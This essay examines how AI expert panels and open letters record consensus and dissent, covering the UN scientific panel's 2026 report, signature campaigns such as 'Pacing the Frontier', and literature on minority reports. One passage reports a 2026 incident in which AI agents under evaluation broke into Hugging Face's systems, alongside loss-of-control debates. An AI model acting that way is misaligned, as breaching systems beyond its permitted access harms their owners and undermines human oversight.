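An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the General Assembly 40 names for the panel's 40 places. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

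The American representative said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet. She also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The selection criteria are public and include expertise, geographical balance and gender balance, but the panel's own account does not explain how reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40.

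This opposition is on the public record, but the two governments voted before the panel had met or produced any findings, so their votes do not show which parts of the July report they would dispute.

Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both from the United States, are members of the panel despite the vote. The US government could decline to put its name to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel's report has no list of supporting countries from which a government could withdraw.

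### Seventeen weeks from first meeting to report

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. They then held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings. The panel published the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. That was 17 weeks after the first meeting, which is less time than the IPCC's comment rounds alone take.

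According to its *FAQ* on the UN website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was to produce its "inaugural annual report" for the Dialogue. The members called what they published a preliminary report and said they would update it through the year.

The report's closing description of its process does not mention outside reviewers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which suggests that most of this consultation was still to come. If so, the only experts who checked the whole draft were its authors. The executive summary and the economy chapter give different starting years, 1945 and 1940, for the same comparison of old and new jobs, and the governance chapter refers readers to the wrong section for the discussion of testing. These errors are minor, but a comment round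 would probably have caught them.

The report lists all 40 panel members as authors, but it names no lead writers and does not show who wrote which chapter. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its human rights office and its peacekeeping department. According to a footnote, the three drafting staff answered to the panel on content and language and to their university on administrative matters. The footnote does not describe what the rapporteurs did.

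### Independence and its limits

The FAQ says that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel repeated this in a September press release. Governments do not approve the text line by line. They also do not get the review that the International AI Safety Report allows, and could read the text only when everyone else did. As UN experts on mission, the members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

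The UN's announcement gave the report more authority than the panel's members had claimed for it. In it, Amandeep Singh Gill, the under-secretary-general who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the report's account of unequal benefits from AI as "independently verified". The members had reviewed other people's research and do not claim to have verified it. The report also does not represent the UN's views.

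Governments cannot remove sentences from the panel's reports, but governments and companies have other ways to influence the panel. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement behind the panel, and a government that dislikes the reports can argue against renewal.

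### What the members say they agreed to

The panel says in its report that its mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The resolution uses neither "consensus" nor "disagreements" and asks only for a synthesis and analysis of research. The panel's members, or the staff who drafted the passage, therefore chose this description themselves.

The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". They presumably meant "unanimous", since "unilateral" means one-sided. The slip is unfortunate in a disclaimer that is supposed to tell readers how far they agree.

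The statement is still more informative than the general disclaimer of the International AI Safety Report, under which a contributor might agree with very little of the text. The panel's members affirm agreement, so readers can reasonably infer that none of the 40 rejects the report as a whole. But the report does not explain whether they did so by voting, signing or simply not objecting. A member could have opposed an entire chapter and still agreed broadly with the rest.

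### Where the report presents competing views

On a fairly strict count, the panel sets out competing views or results on three subjects in a report of 58 pages.

The report covers economic growth most fully. The members write that forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by an order of magnitude. Conservative estimates have AI adding less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital. Intermediate estimates have it raising gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In a full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold, while wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

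The panel also attributes the differences between the forecasts to assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks people will find to do. In a footnote, it adds that most of the disagreement in a large survey of economists and other forecasters remains when everyone assumes the same rate of AI progress. The forecasters therefore disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb the technology.

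The panel also compares two sets of results on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish studies found effects close to zero. In an early section, the members treat the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Institutions may explain the difference, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and a study of a broader group might well find a smaller effect in either country. The members are more cautious in the section on evidence gaps, where they write that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about labour markets.

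The third subject is election interference. In a box on deepfakes, the members write that some experts link recent cases to AI, while others "contest that characterization". They also mention that a platform disputed findings about how it had promoted one presidential candidate. Yet some 15 pages earlier, they write without qualification that AI-generated deepfakes have heavily influenced elections in documented cases. A policymaker who read only the earlier passage would not learn that experts disagree.

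The passages on AI companions and on models that anyone can download describe advantages and drawbacks that the same researcher could accept, so they do not show researchers disagreeing. Companions can reduce loneliness but also encourage dependency, and downloadable models spread the benefits of AI but are hard to control. A more generous count could include these passages.

### Disputes that the report leaves out

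The most important omission is the disagreement among experts about loss of control. The panel writes that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act and that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking, but it does not mention that some experts think the scenario is implausible. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, described this division in February 2026. The panel cites that report several times, so it must have known about the dispute.

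Under the heading of possible trajectories, the panel also gives only one sequence of events, from better reasoning models in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. It mentions shortages of energy and data but does not describe a future in which progress stalls, a possibility that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report allowed for.

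Near its end, the report lists seven evidence gaps as examples of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, jobs, biological and chemical misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and effects on individuals and society. The list does not include loss of control or the pace of progress. The gaps describe missing knowledge, and only the short passage on growth forecasts describes rival positions.

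Some passages come close to policy advice, on which members are especially likely to disagree. For example, the panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with its beneficial uses, and that a UN-based platform is a promising option for dialogue between developers and governments. The report gives no counterarguments to the UN platform, which would be a role for the organisation that hosts the panel.

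### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the report came out, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden published a critique of the panel's procedure, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel "smoothed" its members' views into a broad consensus. They think that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of such a panel's value comes from showing these disagreements.

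They make five proposals:

- The panel should publish its method for reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority positions.
- It should publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence it receives and its responses to experts' feedback.
- Where consensus does not exist, it should present the competing views and the basis for each, in language that shows how strong the evidence is.
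- It should publish each member's interests and details of its funding, with a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules for when members must step aside.
- Donors should pay into a common fund, and a firewall should separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The last two proposals are mainly for governments and the UN secretariat, but the panel could adopt the first three itself. A published threshold would be the simplest to introduce. At present, "broad" could mean that 38 members accepted a disputed sentence or that 25 did. If the panel stated, for instance, that it adopts a finding when at least 32 members support it, readers would know the minimum support behind every finding, and no member would be identified.

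The complaint about interests is also well founded. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. The critics say these omissions are not evidence that donors or companies have captured the panel.

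Other parts of the critique are weaker. Tucker and colleagues write that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over existing harms, mirroring the research interests of some prominent members. But most of the eight sections on the main evidence concern matters such as market concentration, neglected languages, unequal access and human rights. Tucker and colleagues also paraphrase the disclaimer as meaning that no member endorses every point. The wording is that no member is *expected* to, so some may.

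Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. She and her colleagues are therefore criticising how the panel works, not its existence.

### What the Co-Chairs have said

Ressa and Bengio have publicly discussed uncertainty, though more about the state of the science than about their own procedure. When the report came out, Xinhua quoted Ressa as saying that humanity will fail to realise AI's gains if the world stays on its current course, and that the risks are too high. Her remarks are stronger than the executive summary's stated aim of evaluating the evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism".

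At an event in New York on 21 September, several members warned against apocalyptic language about AI. Ressa said that the debate had swung between predicting the end of everything and dismissing the danger. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence. Experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio called for a rational global discussion of the risks, including their uncertainty and severity.

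Bengio's distinction would have improved the July report's treatment of loss of control by showing readers where the evidence ended and where the experts disagreed. But it does not answer the question from Umeå. A reader who knows that experts disagree about extrapolations still does not know whether the panel's members disagree, or how they decide what to print when they do.

Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Remarks like hers give the public some idea of how members differ in emphasis. The report doesn't attribute views to individual members.

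### The September brief and the plans for 2027

On the day of that event, the panel released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

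The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. According to the press release, it neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. This is more careful than the July report, but the brief again states a joint position without saying which experts hold which view.

The press release also gives two interpretations of the incident. The panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) ranks the two in the opposite order and argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The panel did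 consider the explanation the paper prefers, but the press release does not show whether all 40 members agreed on which concern was more serious.

They also asked why the panel had chosen this incident. In July, the panel had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as likely subjects of its briefs, while leaving room for other pressing issues. The incident gave it an obvious reason to change the order, but the press release doesn't identify who made the decision. The article, published on 6 October, lists the panel's "structural opacity" among its complaints, so the critics evidently thought their July questions were still unanswered.

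The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to a Nigerian news report, Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The resolution requires the panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue, so the next report should be ready by then. The members have said they will consult more widely with outside experts, take the outcomes of the first Dialogue into account and accept new tasks from member states. Governments could therefore gain more influence over which subjects the panel covers, though they would still have no say over the wording of its reports.

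## Open statements that collect signatures

A few people write an open statement, usually less than a page long, and then ask others to sign the finished text. Most of those asked can sign or decline but cannot change the text. Someone who signs publicly endorses a particular sentence or paragraph, whereas the members of the UN panel share responsibility for 58 pages and affirm only broad agreement with them. A signature is therefore clearer evidence of what one person accepts, but readers can learn very little from a list of signatures about people who did not sign.

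### Who writes the text

The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter and consulted AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories, who make up nearly all of the 31,810 names now on the list, took no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

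Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names no author and mentions no comment round. Even a statement this short required someone to choose "extinction" over a milder word such as "catastrophe".

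The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released another statement on 22 October 2025, this one on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories call for a ban on developing it, which should stay in place until the public strongly supports such development and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep the technology safe and under control. FLI's website dates the statement 22 September, so FLI probably fixed the text a month early and used the time to recruit well-known signatories. It doesn't seem to have published who wrote the statement. The signatories did not have to agree on what would count as a broad consensus or who would decide that one existed.

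On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. It is unclear who wrote it or who saw drafts.

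Some signatories may have had more influence over the wording than others. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi discusses a phrase he would have worded differently and says organisers argue over such wording "behind the scenes". If so, the few people whose names the organisers most wanted could have asked for changes in return for signing, an option not open to an engineer who signed the published version.

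### Why signed texts are short

Every clause gives people another reason not to sign. Suppose that 90% of a group would accept each clause of a text, that their views on different clauses are independent, and that people sign only if they accept every clause. The share who sign a text of *n* clauses is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five clauses and 12% for twenty. For 90% of the group to sign a text of five clauses, each clause would need about 98% support.

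The assumption that views on different clauses are unrelated is unrealistic, because someone who rejects one claim about the dangers of AI will often reject the next. The overlap between the people who object to different clauses strongly affects how many people accept the whole text. The table gives the share of a group that accepts a whole text when exactly 90% accept each clause.

| Number of clauses | The same people reject every clause | Views on the clauses are unrelated | Objections overlap as little as possible |
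|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 0% |

When a group divides into believers and sceptics, objections to different clauses come mostly from the same people. The overlap is smaller when people dislike a text for different reasons, for example because some find one clause too alarming and others find another too weak. Organisers who want a broad coalition face this second situation, so they have a strong reason to cut clauses. Long reports avoid the problem with a general disclaimer, which lets people appear as contributors without accepting every sentence.

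Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the 22-word statement was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* the day it was released. But DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do so. Someone who wanted to close the AI labs could therefore sign it alongside someone who wanted to increase their funding.

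Drafters can also keep a clause but make it vaguer. According to Thezvi, drafters made the 2026 letter easier to sign by asking for preparation rather than action, writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out the worst outcomes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to the letter clause by clause. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present-day problems such as models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He also thought the opening words "To realize AI's potential" assumed that AI is basically good. Thezvi agreed that "emerging risks" was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but defended the choice because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names. Readers therefore know that the signatories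 accepted the phrase, but not what they took it to mean. Ranges and hedges in long reports have much the same effect.

### Statements that a meeting writes or votes on

Some organisers let signatories work on the text first. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, participants draft a statement in a closed meeting and then sign it. The Safe AI Forum, which helped run the Singapore workshop, convenes these meetings of senior scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a set of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

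Signatories of these statements had a chance to argue over the wording, in a group small enough to discuss every sentence, so their signatures are better evidence of considered agreement than those on the pause letter. However, the organisers choose whom to invite. The discussion is also private, so readers cannot tell from the list of signatories alone whether a participant refused to sign.

FLI used a different method in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. The organisers compiled candidate principles from existing reports on AI, and attendees commented on them before and during the meeting. FLI then polled the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. This left 23 principles, on subjects from research funding to superintelligence, and FLI invited others to sign the whole list.

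The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so it didn't guarantee that anyone accepted all 23. If 100 attendees were split into ten groups of ten, and each group rejected a different one of the first ten principles but accepted the rest, every principle would have at least 90% support. All 23 would pass, even though no attendee accepted the whole list. If instead the same ten people rejected every principle and the other 90 accepted them all, the organisers would retain the same 23 principles.

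An approval threshold applied to each principle separately can guarantee that at least one person accepts all 23 only if it is above 22 out of 23, or about 95.7%. Many attendees at Asilomar probably did accept all or nearly all of the list, because they had come to a conference on beneficial AI and had helped to revise the wording. The Future of Life Institute could have measured this by adding one question to the poll. Its 2023 letter described the principles as "widely-endorsed", which is fair for each one individually.

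The threshold that the Umeå critics want from the UN panel would have the same limit. If each finding needed the support of at least 32 of the 40 members, up to eight could reject it. In a report with five findings, a different eight could reject each one, so that no member accepted the whole report.

### Checking the names

The pause letter had false signatures almost immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was on the list, but he said on Twitter that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The Future of Life Institute explained that people had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, and that somebody had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before the institute was ready to publish. It said that it had improved its process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not give the same assurance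 for the thousands of names further down.

FLI now checks signatures on its open letters at two levels. A signature is "verified" if FLI has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration that they signed. Every other published name goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The email check shows only that somebody controls the address, so a stranger could still sign using an account opened in a professor's name.

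The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. This was easier because there were a few hundred of them, many of them public figures who would have noticed a false signature.

Signature checks on the superintelligence statement probably varied in strictness. People could sign on the statement's own website or through Eko, a campaigning platform. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from the day of release, plex (2025) guessed that Eko checked signatories less strictly and that its signatures counted towards the total. If so, the total of 134,015 signatures on FLI's website combines names of quite different reliability.

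*Pacing the Frontier* has a different difficulty, because many of its signatories are anonymous. A copy of the public list, saved on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, almost a quarter, gave only an employer. Outsiders cannot check these entries, and nobody can recognise a forgery of their own signature among them. The organisers must have had some way of confirming where people worked, but it is unclear how they did so.

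The organisers also had some control over how names appeared. One OpenAI employee is listed as "roon", his online pseudonym. He wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

### Signatories with reservations

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could add a personal comment, and 70 of them had done so on launch day. Most simply support the request, but several qualify it:

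- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research is the right thing to pace, and hopes that the tools will not be "expansive or excessive".
- Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not to slow down while its competitors advance.
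- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe that the current pace is dangerous yet.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he distrusts governments with this technology.

Other signatories went well beyond the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thinks there is "nothing to lose" from slowing down together, which Sawyer's comment contradicts. Bennett and Sawyer could consistently sign the same letter because it concerns only the option of slowing down.

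These comments serve much the same purpose as a minority statement. They are attributed and appear next to the text, and signatories apparently did not need to complete a dispute procedure before commenting, whereas Ciarán Seoighe would have had to under the rules for the interim International AI Safety Report. But only about 6% of the signatories wrote one. The others may have had no reservations, or may not have wanted to express them in front of their employers.

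Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed after the launch. He wrote that the plan works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

Reservations about the pause letter were harder to find, because signatories mostly gave them to journalists or posted them on social media. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told reporters that the letter wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right. FLI replied in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent" and that it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. This position is sensible, but it weakens the main advantage of a signed text, because a reader can no longer infer that each signatory accepts every clause. The pause letter gave signatories plenty to object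 to, since it listed six governance measures besides the pause.

Some people sign because of the effect they expect a statement to have. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the 2026 letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that researchers at each company can now see that researchers at the others are worried too. Jeff Klingner of Google gave nearly the same reason. Someone with this motive might well sign a text they would have written differently.

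Press coverage sometimes overstates what signatories signed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) opens by reporting that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development. The signatories had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and some, such as Hadfield, did not think a slowdown was needed now.

### People who refuse

A signed statement lists only the people who signed, so the public learns of a refusal only if the person speaks up. LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, both explained why they had not signed the pause letter. LeCun rejected its premise. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that it understated the danger and asked for too little, so it would be wrong to count him as an opponent of a pause.

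Organisers occasionally point out who has not signed. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, right after listing executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This was useful information and probably also an attempt to embarrass Meta. The press release gives no reason for the company's absence. By 2026, at least 62 Meta employees, including its chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Gold reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

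Companies can also refuse to sign. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 235 companies signed it. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, stating that it had never advocated a ban on such models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale copying of models through their outputs. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes both texts. The letter's signatories had defended such copying, known as distillation, as a legitimate technique, so Anthropic would probably have struggled to accept at least that clause.

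Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, is an example of how a person's decision to sign can depend on what is being requested. In October 2025 he criticised the superintelligence statement because it gave no details on how to carry out a ban and because a ban would be difficult, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nine months later, by then at OpenAI, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether the world would ever need to slow AI development, but that it needed a plan for doing so. The 2026 letter is no more detailed than the 2025 statement, but its signatories ask for the details to be worked out before anyone decides whether to slow down, which removes much of his objection.

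In the same dispute, the writer Scott Alexander and others defended short statements as a way to motivate people to develop detailed policies. Both sides have a point. Few institutions would work out how to enforce a ban nobody had asked for, but the people who ask for one may find they disagree once they see the details.

### What a signature count leaves out

A signature count leaves out how many people the organisers asked, how many refused, and why. The 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would represent about three-quarters of those asked if the organisers had approached 1,500 employees, but less than 8% if they had approached 15,000.

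On launch day, the researcher Andrew Trask used employee counts from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed, and thezvi reproduces his figures. Signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of some 26,000 people overall. These are rough estimates. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, which would also pick up mentions in the comments. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, for instance in Google's cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower.

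Even an exact percentage would not measure opposition. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter, and people who agreed but feared for their careers or thought signing pointless. The gap between Anthropic and Google may reflect different opinions, or it may exist because Anthropic's chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter, or because the organisers had more friends at Anthropic. Thezvi adds that the share of the best-known employees who signed was much larger than 4%, so the organisers may have concentrated on them.

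Signature lists also depend on who is allowed to sign. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so Soares could not have signed it whatever he thought of it. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called the first signatories "tech leaders" in its headline, but they also included public figures such as Prince Harry.

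Signature counts also change meaning as they grow. The superintelligence statement had about 800 signatures when it appeared, most of which FLI had presumably sought out. It had more than 15,000 by that evening and now has over 134,000, mostly from members of the public responding to the news. The larger number is evidence of public interest, but it adds little evidence about expert opinion beyond the first 800. *Pacing the Frontier* grew more slowly, from 1,134 signatures at launch to 1,324 five days later and eventually 1,386, because far fewer people were eligible.

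A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) of FLI wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had represented "widespread and rapidly growing concern". Its more than 30,000 signatures show that many people were concerned, but measuring how widespread the concern was requires a sample that includes people who were not concerned. Polls released alongside the 2025 statement used such samples and found that about two in three American adults thought superintelligence should not be created at least until it was proven safe. However, a poll cannot show that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta publicly accepted the same sentence, whereas their signatures do.

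## Does recording dissent make a document more reliable or more trusted?

A document is reliable if its statements are accurate and no more confident than the evidence supports. Readers trust it if they believe it and are willing to act on it. Recording dissent can affect the two differently, because readers may trust a panel too much when it hides a dispute and too little when it reports one.

The claim that recording dissent makes a document more reliable rests on arguments and a few historical examples. The evidence on trust comes from experiments on climate and environmental policy, in which visible dissent made people less willing to support action.

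### How the search for agreement removes extreme outcomes

The usual example is the IPCC's 2007 Summary for Policymakers, which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica might flow into the sea much faster, which the models of the time could not simulate.

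In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, so that policymakers focus on the published numbers and lose sight of more extreme possibilities. In the excerpts in Grist's *Climate change* (2007), they point out that West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary had estimated what that ice might contribute after the 21st century, but the 2007 summary did not mention it.

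The top of the projected range also fell, from 0.89 metres in 2001 to 0.59 metres in 2007, according to Grist. A minister who compared the two figures would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although observations since 2001 had shown that the ice-sheet models were inadequate.

This can happen without bad faith. When authors agree about only some processes, they publish a number that covers those, and readers assume it covers all of them. A climate scientist makes this point in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, adding that the disputed processes may be the most important because the biggest changes could come from them.

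Leaving out dissent can change a reader's decision. Suppose eight of ten authors put the chance of a very large rise in sea level at 1%, and the other two put it at 20%. The average is (8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 10, or 4.8%. An engineer who protects against any event with a chance above 2% would strengthen a sea wall based on the average but not the majority's figure. The two authors may be wrong, in which case the average is too high, but the engineer can weigh their view only if the document reports the split.

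Some scientists rejected the criticism of the IPCC. In a letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of making several misleading statements about a premature drive for consensus. The IPCC's summary had in fact warned that larger values "cannot be excluded", and the underlying chapters explained the limits of the models. Oppenheimer and colleagues accept the point about the chapters but reply that such caveats are often cryptic in the summaries or missing from them.

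The dispute is over whether the authors could have given a better number. If no sound method existed, they were right to leave the fast ice flow out of the range, and a minority statement could only have repeated the caveat. Oppenheimer and colleagues think there were alternatives, such as extrapolating from observations or asking specialists for their probability estimates. They are inferring the motive for the silence on West Antarctica, which they say only "presumably" reflects a lack of consensus.

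The philosopher Haixin Dang writes in *Minority Reports* (2023) that later observations were well above the 2007 projection. That projection was for 2100, however, so measurements made so far can test its early pace but not its final figure.

Caution can also come from individual scientists. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blamed scientists' reticence for poor communication of the threat of sea level rise, and wanted a panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and quickly write a plain report. If he was right, allowing dissents would help little, because the people with the most alarming views would be reluctant to write them.

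Ozone depletion is a clearer case of a minority concern that mattered. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, though some worried about them, and the assessments played down this omission. After scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the neglected reactions proved to be the main missing explanation. A fair test would also count the minority concerns that turned out not to matter, which people rarely remember.

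Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed more short reports on single risks, perhaps from competing teams of experts. If two teams published different ranges for the ice sheets, readers would see the disagreement without anyone having to dissent.

Documents about AI can omit reassuring views. Neither the UN panel's July report nor the 2026 Singapore Consensus mentions the experts who think loss of control is implausible. Pressure for agreement may therefore make a text either more alarming or more reassuring, depending on what most of its writers believe.

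### Whether panels should aim for consensus

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists. They think demanding unanimity harms the discussion and makes it less transparent. On their account, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation improves when the majority faces a minority it cannot dismiss.

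One proposal is for panels to seek a consensus that is partly about content and partly about procedure. It builds on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which people agree to treat a statement as their group's position even if some privately doubt it. A panel member who opposes a finding but considers the discussion fair could therefore accept the finding as the panel's view.

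The UN panel's "broad" agreement could be of this sort, but readers would need to know something about the deliberation before relying on its quality, and the panel has published very little about it.

Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues from history that consensus has no special status as a sign of rationality or truth, because science has often progressed without it. She wants philosophers to work out instead when dissent is reasonable.

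Despite these arguments, agreement still has value as evidence, but how much depends on how people reached it. If forty experts from different backgrounds arrive at the same answer through several independent lines of evidence, readers have good reason to believe it, but they have much less if the experts share the same training or gave way because a meeting had to end.

The chapter *Scientific consensus-seeking* distinguishes two complaints about the IPCC. Oppenheimer and colleagues object that consensus-seeking produces conservative results, while Beatty and Moore object that it conceals legitimate disagreement. Even if the IPCC's numbers were as good as the evidence allowed, the second complaint could still be right.

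Dang proposes that when a group cannot agree, it should publish a signed minority report with the majority's. In Dang's view, a majority report alone is little better than a forced consensus, since it hides people's reasons for disagreeing.

The proposal could improve a document by letting readers compare two interpretations of the same evidence and see where they differ. The majority may also write more carefully because they expect the minority to respond. Dang quotes the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who said nothing was better than "an impressive dissent" for getting the author of a majority opinion to refine it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk expects the same effect in scientific committees.

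The Many Smiles Collaboration brought together 21 labs, including supporters and critics of the theory, to test whether facial expressions influence emotions. Its members agreed from the start to publish any serious dissent as a supplement to the main paper. After collecting data from nearly 4,000 participants, they were able to deal with their disagreements in the paper itself, and nobody wrote a supplement. Members said the plan had given them confidence that they would get credit for their work even if they disagreed with the result.

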